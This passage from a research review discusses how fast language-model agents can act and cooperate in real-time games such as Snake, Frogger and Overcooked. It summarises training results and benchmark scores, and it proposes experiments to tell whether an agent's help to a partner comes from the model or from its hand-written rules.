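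The division of labour in DPT-Agent also makes its helpful acts hard to interpret as moral behaviour. If the agent brings its partner an ingredient, the language model may have decided to help, or the hand-written rules may have sent the agent there anyway. To tell which, researchers would need to run the rules alone in the same situations and count only the help that the model adds.

### Training models to keep up

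In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to decide when to think and when to act. It learned to play Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, while the clock was running. The model received new information about the game in the middle of its reasoning, so it could revise its plan before acting. The researchers started with a slow clock and gradually sped it up.

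When the time between steps shrank from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained without a clock lost at least 97% of its reward. The model with the new training lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a new one. In Snake, all three parts of the training helped, and gradually increasing the speed made a large difference on practised tasks when time was short.

At the speed that Wen and colleagues measured, generating 50 tokens takes about 2.4 seconds, about four times as long as people took to respond in Friedman and Oprea's game. A small model may be faster. If both players took 2.4 seconds to respond, the formula for that game would predict 49% cooperation in the Hard setting instead of 87%.

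Even models that answer faster may struggle with real-time tasks. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) compares live tasks with versions that pause while the model thinks. Even with pauses, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, solved only 29.8% of the real-time tasks. Pausing also raised its success rate from 20.4% to 31.4% on tasks that required reasoning about changes over time but no quick action. The model therefore seems to have had trouble both following a changing scene and responding quickly.

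All of these real-time tests measure skill. Snake and Frogger have no partner, and the two chefs in *Overcooked* share a score, so a model never has to choose between its own points and its partner's. Giving the chefs separate scores, as Oliveira and colleagues did, would create that choice. Researchers could then run each game live and with pauses. A model that shares onions only when the game pauses is probably too slow to help in live play. If a model does not share onions even during pauses, researchers could ask it what its partner needs, to check whether it had detected the need.
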